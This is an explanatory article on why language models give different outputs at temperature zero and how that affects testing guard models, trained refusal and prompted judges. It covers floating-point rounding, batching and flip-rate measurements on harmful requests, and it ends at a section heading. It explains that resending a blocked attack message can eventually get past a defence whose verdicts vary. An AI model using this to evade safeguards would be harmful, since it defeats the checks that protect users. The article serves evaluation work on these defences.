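# Non-determinism at temperature zero and the measurement of model-based defences

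## What do "temperature zero" and "model-based defence" mean?

Many applications built on a language model use a second model, known as a guard model, to screen what users send. Suppose a user asks such an application for help breaking into a company's network. The guard model labels the message unsafe, and the application blocks it. A minute later the user sends exactly the same message, and the guard model labels it safe. The guard model, its instructions and its settings are the same both times, including a temperature of 0, which is supposed to remove all randomness from the model's choice of words.

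Engineers call this behaviour, where the same input leads to different outputs, non-determinism. It is a nuisance in most software, but in a security control it also undermines testing. A tester who sent the message once would have recorded the defence as either working or broken, depending on when they sent it.

### How a model picks its next word

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which in English range from a single character to a whole word. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* gives the example of "ChatGPT is great!", which breaks into six tokens: "Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!". The model writes one token at a time. At each step, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software then uses those scores to pick one token and adds it to the text that the model reads at the next step.

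Between the scores and the pick stands a formula, the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, write the probability of token *i* as

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{y_j/T}}$$

where *y* stands for a token's logit, *N* for the number of tokens in the vocabulary and *T* for the temperature. In ordinary use the software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so a token with a 30% probability comes up about three times in ten.

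To illustrate the effect of *T*, suppose a guard model is about to write its label and has only three candidates, with logits of 3.0 for "unsafe", 2.5 for "safe" and 1.0 for "unclear".

| Temperature | "unsafe" (3.0) | "safe" (2.5) | "unclear" (1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46.6% | 36.3% | 17.1% |
| 1 | 57.4% | 34.8% | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 72.1% | 26.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.0001% |

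The logits are the same in every row, but lowering the temperature raises the odds of "unsafe" against "safe", which equal *e* raised to the power 0.5/*T*. The odds are about 1.6 to 1 at a temperature of 1 and about 148 to 1 at 0.1, and they grow without limit as *T* approaches zero. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so inference software treats 0 as a special case. It skips the random draw and takes the token with the largest logit, whose probability approaches 1 as *T* approaches zero. This rule is usually called greedy decoding or greedy sampling.

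Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, however small its lead. If "unsafe" has a logit of 2.501 and "safe" has 2.500, sampling at temperature 1 would split almost evenly between the two, while greedy decoding would pick "unsafe" every time. If the logit for "safe" rose by 0.002, greedy decoding would pick "safe" every time. Temperature 0 therefore removes the randomness of sampling but makes the result of a close call depend entirely on the last digits of the logits.

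Picking the largest logit involves no chance, so two runs on the same prompt at temperature zero should give identical outputs as long as their logits are the same. If the first token is the same in both runs, the model faces the same text at the second step, picks the same second token, and so on to the end. On a working server, the logits often differ slightly between runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that this is chiefly because the arithmetic depends on how many requests the server is processing together.

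People who want repeatable results often also fix a random seed, which is the starting value of the generator that supplies the random numbers for the draw. Two runs with the same seed use the same sequence of numbers. The seed has no effect under greedy decoding because there is no draw. At higher temperatures it makes the draws repeatable, but it does not stop the logits from varying between runs.

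Atil and colleagues set the temperature to 0, fixed the seed, and ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave word-for-word the same response in all ten runs on 46% of the questions in a navigation task and on none of the questions in a college mathematics task. Its answers varied less than its wording, with all ten runs agreeing on 99.6% of the navigation questions and 50% of the mathematics questions. These are older models doing exam questions, so the percentages do not carry over to a security control today, but the gap between the two measures does. A refusal can change its wording from run to run and remain a refusal, so a test of a defence has to measure the decision rather than the text.

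### Three kinds of model-based defence

A model-based defence is a security control whose decision comes from a model rather than from a fixed rule, such as a list of banned words. The three common kinds differ mainly in their position in the system.

In trained refusal, the developer trains the main model, the one that answers the user, to decline certain requests, and adds no separate component. The decision is part of the reply, so an outsider learns of it by reading the reply. The model may decline, comply, or apologise and then give part of what the user asked for.

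A guard model is a separate model that only classifies text. It can check the user's message before the main model receives it, or check the reply either during generation or before the user sees it. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, classifiers for cyber and biology misuse run as the model generates its output, and generation sometimes pauses for several seconds while they review it. Anthropic ships Claude Opus 5 with cybersecurity classifiers, and a developer can have requests refused by the classifiers run again on the older Claude Opus 4.8. With that setup, if a classifier made different decisions on two runs of the same request, different models would answer.

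Some guard models write their label as a token, like the one in the example above. Others output a number between 0 and 1, which the application compares with a threshold. These have no temperature setting because they don't pick a token, but their decisions can still change between runs when the score is close to the threshold. For a guard that writes one of two labels, greedy decoding is equivalent to applying a threshold at the point where both labels are equally likely.

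The third kind, the prompted judge, is a general-purpose model that receives a written policy and a text and decides whether the text complies. Developers can use a judge anywhere they could use a guard model, and also to check an AI agent's actions before it takes them, such as sending an email. Judges are quick to set up because developers can change the policy by editing a prompt. Many judges write out their reasoning before giving a decision, and each extra token is another chance for a near-tie between candidate tokens to resolve differently from one run to the next. Atil and colleagues found that agreement between runs fell as outputs grew longer, for both the extracted answers and the raw text.

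A defence's position also determines what it can achieve. A check that runs before a reply is sent can block it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes misalignment monitoring for GPT-6 Astra that triggers alerts and runs asynchronously, meaning the model doesn't wait for it. An alert may come after the harmful output has been sent, so testers have to decide before testing whether an alert counts as a block.

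Large applications often stack several of these defences. A message may have to get past an input guard, the main model's own training and an output guard, so a test of one layer can give a very different result from a test of the whole stack on the same message.

### What a test counts

A defence's verdict is its decision to block or pass one input in one run. A failure is a run in which the defence lets an attack through. Blocking a harmless message is also an error, and a serious one for users, but measuring it requires a separate test with harmless inputs.

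The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, which is the number of times the defence fails divided by the number of attempted attacks. This definition leaves open what counts as an attempt. Suppose a tester sends 100 attack messages five times each, and the defence fails in 20 of the 500 runs. The rate is 4% if each run counts as an attempt. If the 20 failures come from 12 different messages, and the tester counts a message as successful when at least one of its runs gets through, the rate is 12%. Both figures are correct, so a published rate means little without the number of repeats and the counting rule.

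After each run, a scorer decides whether it was a failure. The scorer can be a person, a program that searches for certain phrases, or another model. It only has to read the label from a guard model, but with trained refusal it has to interpret a whole reply. A scorer is easy to confuse with a prompted judge because both may use the same model and a similar prompt. The judge acts while the request is in progress and can stop an attack, whereas the scorer only affects the recorded result.

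A message's per-input failure probability is how often it gets through the defence when sent repeatedly. Some messages may get through nearly always and others never. The attack success rate, counted by run, estimates the average of these probabilities over the messages in the test. It therefore doesn't separate variation on a single input from variation across inputs, and very different defences can have the same average.

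Suppose two defences face the same 100 attack messages and both fail 10% of the time. The first lets the same ten messages through in every run and blocks the other 90. The second has a 10% chance of letting each message through, independently in every run. If the tester sends each message once, the first defence fails exactly ten times and the second fails about ten times, so the tester can't tell them apart from the totals. Sending every message a second time reveals the difference, because the first defence fails on the same ten messages while the second fails on a mostly different set, with an average of one message common to both rounds.

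The difference matters a lot to an attacker. Resending one of the 90 blocked messages to the first defence never works, but ten independent attempts with any message against the second have a probability of 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%, of succeeding at least once. It also matters to a developer, who can study the ten messages that get past the first defence and fix any weakness they all exploit, but has no such list for the second. Real defences presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, and finding out where requires repeated runs on the same inputs.

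### What providers promise about temperature 0

Most providers acknowledge that the same input can produce different outputs at temperature 0. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* says that a temperature of 0 always selects the highest-probability token, but that responses are only "mostly deterministic, but a small amount of variation is still possible". Anthropic notes in its software library that even at 0.0, "the results will not be fully deterministic". Cohere's *Temperature* says, however, that a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output". That is true of the selection rule alone, but for a model running on a shared server it is true only if the logits also stay fixed.

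Promises about seeds are equally weak. OpenAI introduced its seed setting in 2023 alongside a system fingerprint, a code identifying the server configuration. It warned of a small chance that responses would differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all matched. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud, calls some variability under those conditions "not uncommon". By November 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion* listed both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated, meaning developers should stop relying on them, and still stated that "Determinism is not guaranteed". Google Cloud also offers only a "best effort" for a fixed seed.

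The larger change in 2026 is that several leading models no longer accept a temperature setting. From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, Anthropic returns an error for any value other than the default, and reminds developers who used 0 for determinism that it "never guaranteed identical outputs". OpenAI tells developers to remove both temperature and log probabilities from GPT-6 requests unless they switch reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow. Log probabilities would show a tester how close the model came to choosing a different token.

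Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google's service ignores the temperature setting. Future generations will return an error instead. A test script written for an older Gemini model will therefore run on these two without an error, and its author may report results "at temperature 0" when the setting had no effect. For determinism, Google now suggests explicit rules in the system instruction, the standing text that a developer places ahead of the conversation. Clear rules may well widen the gap between the top two logits and so make near-ties rarer, but they don't stop the logits from varying between runs.

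A tester who examines trained refusal in one of these models therefore cannot request greedy decoding, and repeated runs may include random sampling as well as any numerical variation. Temperature 0 is still available on some smaller and older hosted models, and to anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights on their own machines. But Thinking Machines Lab reports that outputs at temperature 0 vary even when users run models on their own hardware with the open-source programs vLLM and SGLang.

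## Why does the same input give different outputs at temperature zero?

Greedy decoding involves no chance, so the variation has to come from the logits. A model computes them through billions of additions, and the processor rounds as it goes. The rounded total depends on the order of the additions, which on a shared server depends on how much other work is running. The resulting differences are tiny and usually don't affect the text. But when two tokens are nearly tied for the highest logit, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token.

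### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which works like scientific notation, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Language models commonly run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps eight significant binary digits, or a little over two decimal ones. The gaps between the values bfloat16 can hold grow with the size of the numbers. The next value after 1 is 1.0078125, while values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart.

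*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, where the next number above 1 is 1.0078125. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 to that gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. The order of addition therefore changes the total by one step of the format.

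In the 32-bit format FP32, which keeps 24 significant binary digits, both orders give the same total for these three numbers. But FP32 only reduces the problem. Yuan and colleagues show that 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 still give different totals in FP32 when added in different orders. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, shuffled and added them 10,000 times, and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

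A program that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same rounding errors every time. For rounding to make the outputs differ, something has to change the order.

### Do parallel threads finish in a random order?

A GPU, the type of processor that runs most language models, has many cores working in parallel. According to a popular explanation, the cores finish in an unpredictable order, and each adds its result to a running total as soon as it is done. The total would then vary even between identical runs on an otherwise idle machine. Some GPU programs do work this way, using an operation called an atomic add, which guarantees that every result is added but does not guarantee the order. Yuan and colleagues give a similar explanation, in which thread scheduling determines the order of the additions.

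Thinking Machines Lab quotes their description and rejects it for the forward pass, which is the computation that turns a text into logits. The lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times in bfloat16, and every result matched the first bit for bit. The cores were working in parallel and rounding throughout, so the results should have differed if the popular explanation were right. The lab also points out that a typical forward pass contains no atomic adds. A batch usually supplies enough separate sums for each core to have its own, and where several cores share a sum, the software combines their subtotals in a fixed order. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) agree in *LLM-42* that the forward pass does not use atomic operations for its sums.

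Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tested this on a whole model, the small Qwen2.5-0.5B. They ran each text twice alone and then once in a batch of 32. The two solo runs gave the same top token at all 32,640 positions. Batching changed the top token at 320 positions (about 1%) in bfloat16, at 45 in FP16, another 16-bit format, and at none in FP32. If random timing were the cause, the two solo runs should have differed too.

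One exception is a classic way of splitting up a matrix multiplication that combines the partial results with atomic adds (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*). A serving stack that used it could give varying results even with no other traffic. Anyone who controls the server can check for this by repeating a request while the server is otherwise idle, as Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did.

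### How the batch changes the order

Servers process requests in batches because reading a model's weights from memory is slow, and one read can serve many requests. New requests join the batch as they arrive and finished ones leave, so its size varies with traffic. Each operation in the model runs as a kernel, a program written for the GPU. Libraries contain several kernels for the same operation, each fastest for matrices of a certain shape, which depends partly on the number of requests in the batch. When the batch size changes, the library may switch to a kernel that adds the numbers in a different order.

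A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's numerical results do not depend on the other requests in its batch or on their number. Most kernels in common use are not batch-invariant. The other requests can change how the additions in a request's calculation are grouped, but not the numbers being added, so no information leaks between users. The system as a whole is deterministic, because the same set of requests in the same batches always gives the same outputs. But a user controls only one of those requests, and the others are effectively random to that user.

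Three operations in a language model involve long sums, and Thinking Machines Lab explains how each of them can lose batch invariance.

RMSNorm is the simplest case. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and RMSNorm rescales the list by its root mean square, which requires adding up the squares. When the batch has many tokens, each core adds up the squares for a whole list. When there are fewer tokens than cores, some cores would be idle, so a fast kernel divides each list among several cores and then adds their subtotals. The same list can therefore give a slightly different result on a quiet server than on a busy one.

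Matrix multiplication makes up most of a model's computation. Every number in the output is a sum of products, and the kernel divides the output into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to a core. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, cut into tiles of 128 by 128, makes only 64 tiles, which is too few to keep a large GPU busy, so the kernel may also split each sum into parts and distribute those across cores. GPUs also have circuits called tensor cores that multiply small blocks of numbers at once. Tensor cores have different instructions for different block sizes, and each instruction may add numbers in its own order. For a single request, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores.

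Attention lets a model use the earlier tokens of a text, so its sums have more terms as the text gets longer. The server stores intermediate results for those tokens in the KV cache to avoid computing them again. A model generates one token at a time for each request, which leaves little work to divide among the cores. Kernels therefore often split the stored tokens into groups and assign them to different cores. With 1,000 stored tokens and four groups, each core handles 250. The number of groups can depend on how many cores the other requests have left free.

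Attention also depends on how the server splits a single request. Many servers use chunked prefill, processing a long prompt in several pieces so that it does not delay other requests. Suppose an attention kernel processes tokens in blocks of 32 and handles stored and new tokens separately. A prompt of 128 tokens processed in one go fills four blocks. If the server has already stored 80 of the tokens and then processes the other 48, the stored part takes three blocks and the new part takes two. The kernel then adds up five subtotals instead of four for the same text.

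Prefix caching has the same effect. A server stores its results for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another request starts with the same text. A prompted judge is well suited to this because it puts the same written policy before every text it checks. Whether the policy is still in the cache depends on recent traffic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) lists both the prefix cache and changing batches as reasons why SGLang's outputs vary at temperature 0.

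Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, measured how often such changes alter the logits. They ran two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, on a single GPU with the default settings of vLLM and SGLang. For each pair of runs on the same text, they compared all the logits bit by bit. The table gives the number of pairs that matched exactly.

| What differed between the runs | vLLM, Llama | SGLang, Llama | vLLM, Gemma | SGLang, Gemma |
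|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and order of the batch | 177 of 296 | 156 of 296 | 70 of 296 | 81 of 296 |
| Chunking of the prompt | 49 of 90 | 50 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 42 of 90 |
| Reading a text in one go, or writing it token by token | 53 of 384 | 59 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
| Reuse of a cached beginning | 3 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

The table counts a mismatch if even one bit of one logit differs, so it shows how often the arithmetic changed. The text changes far less often. The table also shows that batch size is only one of several causes. The third row matters for servers that use speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all at once. *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (2026) compares a method of this type with ordinary decoding. Both methods used greedy decoding, but rounding differences led to different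 results on up to seven problems per test.

A larger batch does not always change the output more. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes running one prompt on Qwen3-8B, first alone and then in four batches. The output diverged from the solo run at the 58th token in a batch of eight, but matched it throughout in a batch of 32 and two batches of 128. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also got exactly the same statistics for batches of 16, 32 and 64, which suggests that the library used the same order of summation for all three. The variation therefore resembles a switch between a few fixed calculations more than continuous noise.

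Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how often batching changed the gap between the top two logits on one GPU. For texts of 384 tokens, the gap changed at about 54% of positions in batches of 8 and 16, but at no positions in a batch of 32. For texts of 512 tokens, it didn't change at any position for any of the three batch sizes. Someone who tested only 512-token texts would wrongly conclude that the system was also perfectly repeatable for shorter ones.

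### When a small shift changes the winner

Suppose a guard model writes either "block" or "pass", and both tokens have logits of about 20. Bfloat16 can store 20.000 and 20.125 but no value between them, so logits in that range round down below 20.0625 and up above it. The numbers below are invented, but the step size of 0.125 is real.

| Serving condition | "block" before and after rounding | "pass" before and after rounding | Result |
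|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 20.064 → 20.125 | 20.058 → 20.000 | "block" |
| Batch of 8 | 20.061 → 20.000 | 20.058 → 20.000 | exact tie |
| Batch of 32 | 20.061 → 20.000 | 20.064 → 20.125 | "pass" |

No logit moves by more than 0.006 before rounding, but the attack is blocked in the first row and gets through in the last. The middle row is a tie, so the software needs a rule to break it. Cooper and colleagues observed software choosing the token with the lower vocabulary number, which is unrelated to whether the message is dangerous. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that exact ties do occur in bfloat16, where the gap between the top two logits is either zero or at least one full step. A server that computes the final logits in FP32 has much finer steps, but rounding in earlier layers can still change those logits.

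Yuan and colleagues found a near-tie like this between two runs of the same question. In one run, the next word was "know", with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In the other, "have" was ahead of "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. The ratio of the two probabilities in the first run corresponds to a logit gap of 0.125, which is exactly one bfloat16 step for logits between 16 and 32.

Larger measurements also show that outputs change where the top candidates have similar scores. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared five models' outputs at various batch sizes with a reference run that used a fixed order of summation. Batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens, counting only up to the first difference in each text. For the four instruction-following models, the replacement token was always among the top three candidates. For the fifth, a reasoning model, it was among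 the top eight in 88% of cases. Cooper and colleagues, who compared different types of GPU, found a median logit gap of 0.125 at the point where two bfloat16 outputs first differed. The typical gap across all positions was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, so most tokens are not at risk of changing.

About 1% of the positions had a gap below 0.1, and the number below smaller thresholds fell roughly in proportion to the threshold. Making the arithmetic ten times more precise therefore makes changes in the output about ten times rarer, but only arithmetic that gives identical results every time removes them completely.

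### One prompt, 1,000 completions

Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect on a large model. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight account for at most eight of the 80 distinct texts, so the other 992 must have split later into at least 72.

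The lab then repeated the experiment with batch-invariant kernels, and all 1,000 completions were identical. This is the best evidence for the lab's explanation, because the lab changed only the suspected cause and the variation disappeared. The experiment used only one prompt on one model, so the 80 texts show that the effect can be large but don't give a rate for other prompts. The first two branches are also both true, since Queens is part of New York City.

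### The number and type of GPUs

Hardware also affects the order of summation. A large model often runs on several GPUs, which each compute part of a sum and then combine the parts, so using more GPUs splits the sum into more parts. Gond and colleagues note that one common method passes subtotals around a ring of GPUs, and that its order of addition depends on the batch size and on a request's position in the batch.

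Yuan and colleagues tested these factors together. They ran four models with greedy decoding on two types of Nvidia GPU, the L40S and the A100, with two or four GPUs and batches of 8, 16 or 32, which makes 12 combinations. Two of the models, both distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, write out long reasoning before they answer. The table shows how much the bfloat16 results varied across the 12 combinations on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

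| Model | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Average standard deviation of answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 119 |

With 30 problems, each one is worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points is about three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point. Its wording was much less stable than its scores, with more than 90% of the MATH500 problems getting at least two different responses across the 12 combinations, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The lengths also need to be interpreted carefully, because Yuan and colleagues let the reasoning models write up to 32,768 tokens and the other two only 2,048.

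Yuan and colleagues also measured how much the probability of the chosen token varied with each factor separately. It tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S, and more in small batches than in large ones. They suggest that batch size matters because small batches need more sequential steps, in which rounding errors build up. They did not test that explanation directly, and the kernel switching that Thinking Machines Lab describes could also contribute.

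Cooper and colleagues separated the effect of GPU type from that of batch composition more cleanly, using three small models and four sets of problems. Between 31% and 100% of problems got a different output on at least one pair of GPU types. On the same GPU, they changed only the random seed, which has no direct effect under greedy decoding but did change how requests were batched. Between 6% and 25% of the pairs of runs differed in ten of the 12 combinations of model and problem set. None differed in the other two, although both covered just the 30 AIME problems. In this experiment at least, switching GPU type changed far more outputs than ordinary variation in the batch did. If a provider spreads its traffic over several GPU types, both the GPU type and the batch may vary between repeats of the same request.

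Thinking Machines Lab expects outputs to depend on load on CPUs and TPUs (Google's AI chips) as well as on GPUs. But Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the operations that varied on Nvidia hardware gave bit-identical results on Apple hardware. The dependence therefore comes from how people write the software and is not an unavoidable property of floating-point numbers.

### Why long reasoning amplifies the differences

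A longer output gives a near-tie more chances to appear. If the chance that a token changes is *p* at every step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one change in *L* tokens is

$$1 - (1 - p)^L$$

Chu and colleagues measured a *p* of 0.48% for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500. At that rate, a guard model that writes a single token has a 0.48% chance of writing a different one, a judge that writes 100 tokens has a 38% chance of at least one change, and one that writes 1,000 tokens has a 99% chance. These figures assume that the order of summation differs between the two runs throughout, but two runs on a steady server may use the same order most of the time. They also ignore that some texts contain many close calls and others hardly any. When Cooper and colleagues used the same formula with gaps and shifts they had measured, it typically predicted about one and a half times the real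 rate.

Yuan and colleagues describe small errors as accumulating while the model writes. Chu and colleagues looked for this build-up by tracking how far the KV cache in a batched run strayed from the reference run. The difference stayed flat until the first changed token. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it then jumped by a factor of 41 for one half of the cache and 44 for the other. The other four models showed the same pattern with jumps of different sizes. Long texts therefore seem risky mainly because they contain more points where the top two tokens are nearly tied, and much less because small errors accumulate.

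After the first differing token, the two runs continue from different text. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests alone and then again on a server with other traffic, with 512 tokens of output each. In the 80 requests they plot, the two outputs commonly matched for hundreds of tokens. But once they differed, the next stretch of matching tokens had a length close to zero for most requests.

If a judge reasons before it decides, an early change like this could replace "However" with "Therefore" and lead to a different argument. Many of these splits still end in the same decision. Atil and colleagues similarly found that repeated runs matched in their answers more often than in their wording. The reasoning models in Yuan and colleagues' study also tended to have smaller probability gaps between their top two tokens, so a reasoning judge may be more likely to diverge at each token, in addition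 to generating more tokens.

### Mixture-of-experts routing

Many large models use a design called mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain many separate sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, each such layer has 128 experts and uses eight per token. People sometimes cite routing as a cause of variation at temperature 0, and they may mean either of two different mechanisms.

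Some mixture-of-experts models process each token with the eight highest-scoring experts. If the eighth and ninth experts have almost the same score, a rounding difference can swap them. A different sub-network then processes the token, which changes the numbers far more than the rounding did. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this on Qwen3-30B-A3B in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*. About 10% of routing decisions differed between two computations on the same text, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Forcing both computations to use the same experts removed most of the extra disagreement this model showed over a similar model without experts.

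However, Ma and colleagues compared SGLang with Megatron, a program for training models. Two different programs are likely to disagree more than two runs of the same server, so the 10% is not an estimate of how often routing changes between repeated requests. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) states that the choice of expert can also differ from run to run in ordinary floating-point software when the experts' scores are nearly tied, but gives no rate in that discussion.

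The other mechanism arises in systems that limit how many tokens each expert can take from a group. Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, point out that when a group mixes tokens from different inputs, those tokens compete for places. One user's output could then depend on what other users wrote, not just on how many there were. This would be true even if the arithmetic were exact.

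Whether tokens compete for space in an expert depends on the serving stack. *RankLane* (2026) describes limits on this space as a practice in training systems, and notes that dropping a token's assignment when the model is in use would change its output. Some developers avoid these limits even in training, as the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes. The model in the Feynman experiment is also a mixture of experts, and its 1,000 completions became identical when Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order of summation. Routing may have amplified the rounding differences there, but it did not add variation of its own. The near-tie mechanism is therefore well supported as an amplifier, though these studies did not measure its share of the variation on a live service. Competition for space is possible in principle, but outsiders usually can't check whether a closed model's servers allow it.

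### Model updates and other changes that look similar

All of these causes leave the model unchanged. A provider can also replace the model behind an existing name, edit hidden instructions or adjust a filter without announcing it. Outputs then change because the system is different, and making the arithmetic deterministic would not restore the old behaviour.

Timing can help distinguish a model update from the effects of batching. After an update, results shift on a particular date and stay shifted, while batching effects come and go within minutes and the earlier output keeps reappearing. Repeats sent close together mostly show batching effects, and a comparison between weeks can include both. The distinction is less clear during a gradual rollout, when some requests go to the old version and some to the new one. OpenAI's system fingerprint, now deprecated, would have given some warning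 of a configuration change.

Restarting can change the arithmetic because some software times several versions of a kernel when it starts and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues repeated this selection on a single GPU, the choice changed for one of nine matrix shapes because two versions were almost equally fast.

Sometimes the input only appears to be the same. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the system instructions, so two runs on either side of midnight send the model different text. Cooper and colleagues found that a change of date alone could make outputs differ between GPU types on up to 37.6% of prompts where they would otherwise have matched. They fixed the date in all their reported experiments. A tester who wants to know whether a defence is non-deterministic has to compare the complete text that reaches the model, including everything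 the application adds to the user's message.

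## How often does a defence change its verdict on an identical input?

Three research projects have repeated harmful requests at temperature 0 and counted how often the decision, not just the wording, changed. Their figures range from about 0.16% to 12%. Much of that gap arises because the projects counted different things.

### Changed text and changed decisions

Atil and colleagues measure agreement between runs in two ways. Raw-output agreement is the share of questions on which all *N* runs gave the same response, character for character. Parsed-answer agreement is the share on which all *N* runs gave the same answer in any wording, so "The answer is a)" matches "a) is the answer". In a task about humorous edits of band names and film titles, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 95.2% of the questions, but it did not write the same text all ten times on any question.

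The flip rate of a defence is 100% minus its agreement on the verdict, which would be 4.8% in this example. It depends on the number of runs, because a single dissenting run is enough to break the agreement. Suppose a guard model blocks a certain message with a probability of 90%, independently in each run. The chance that *N* runs include both verdicts is

$$1 - 0.9^N - 0.1^N$$

The chance of seeing the verdict change is 18% with two runs, 41% with five and 65% with ten. The guard model is equally unstable each time, but more runs give the tester more chances to notice. Flip rates from tests with different numbers of repeats are therefore not directly comparable.

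A flip rate also doesn't show how many runs differed, since a message that gets through once in ten runs counts the same as one that gets through five times. Atil and colleagues partly addressed this by reporting a best case and a worst case. On college mathematics, GPT-4o answered 88% of the questions correctly in at least one of ten runs, but only 44% correctly in every run. The median run scored 69%. For a defence, the corresponding figures would be the share of attacks it blocks at least once and the share it blocks every time. The share blocked every time is what matters to an attacker who can resend a message, but a test with one run per message estimates a figure between the two.

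### Five greedy runs of 876 harmful requests

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of trained refusal. Four models with downloadable weights and about 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The requests did not include the extra text that attackers add to get past a model's training.

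Larsen ran every request with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for 20 runs per model and 70,080 responses in total. The seed has no direct effect under greedy decoding, so the five runs at temperature 0 are repeats. All runs used vLLM with a batch size of 32 and no special settings for determinism.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, then labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance (limited information with caveats or warnings), or full compliance. A request counted as flipped if its five responses received more than one label.

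| Model | Flip rate at temperature 0 | Flip rate at temperature 1 | Average share of runs with the most common label, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 98.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 97.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 96.7% |

Greedy decoding cut the average flip rate across the four models from 19.4% to 7.8%. Llama's rate fell by more than three quarters, but Qwen 3's fell by only about a third.

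The last column lets us work out how evenly the runs split. For Llama, 1.5% of all runs disagreed with the most common label, and all of these came from the 5.1% of requests that flipped. Within those requests, about 29% of runs disagreed with the most common label, or roughly one and a half out of five. The other three models give almost the same figure. The typical flipped request therefore split four to one or three to two, and anyone who resent it a few times would probably see both decisions. Five runs would usually miss a request that flips once in a hundred runs, so a longer test would find more requests that flip, many of them less often.

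Larsen also compared the response texts. All five greedy responses were byte-identical for 73.4% of the requests on Llama 3.1 8B and 17.6% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama's text changed on 233 requests and its label on about 45, while Qwen's text changed on 722 and its label on 81. Qwen's wording changed about three times as often as Llama's, but its label changed less than twice as often.

The requests with five identical responses also test the scorer, because identical texts should receive identical labels. Claude gave mixed labels to one of the 643 such requests for Llama and to nine of the 154 for Qwen 2.5. At least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips therefore come from the scorer, not the model. The true number may well be higher, because a scorer can be just as inconsistent about responses that differ slightly, which this check cannot detect. Larsen had left the scorer at its default temperature of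 1, which probably contributed to the inconsistency. Larsen was unable to run the check for Qwen 3 or Gemma, so the rates in the table combine changes in the model with changes in the scoring.

### Which requests flip

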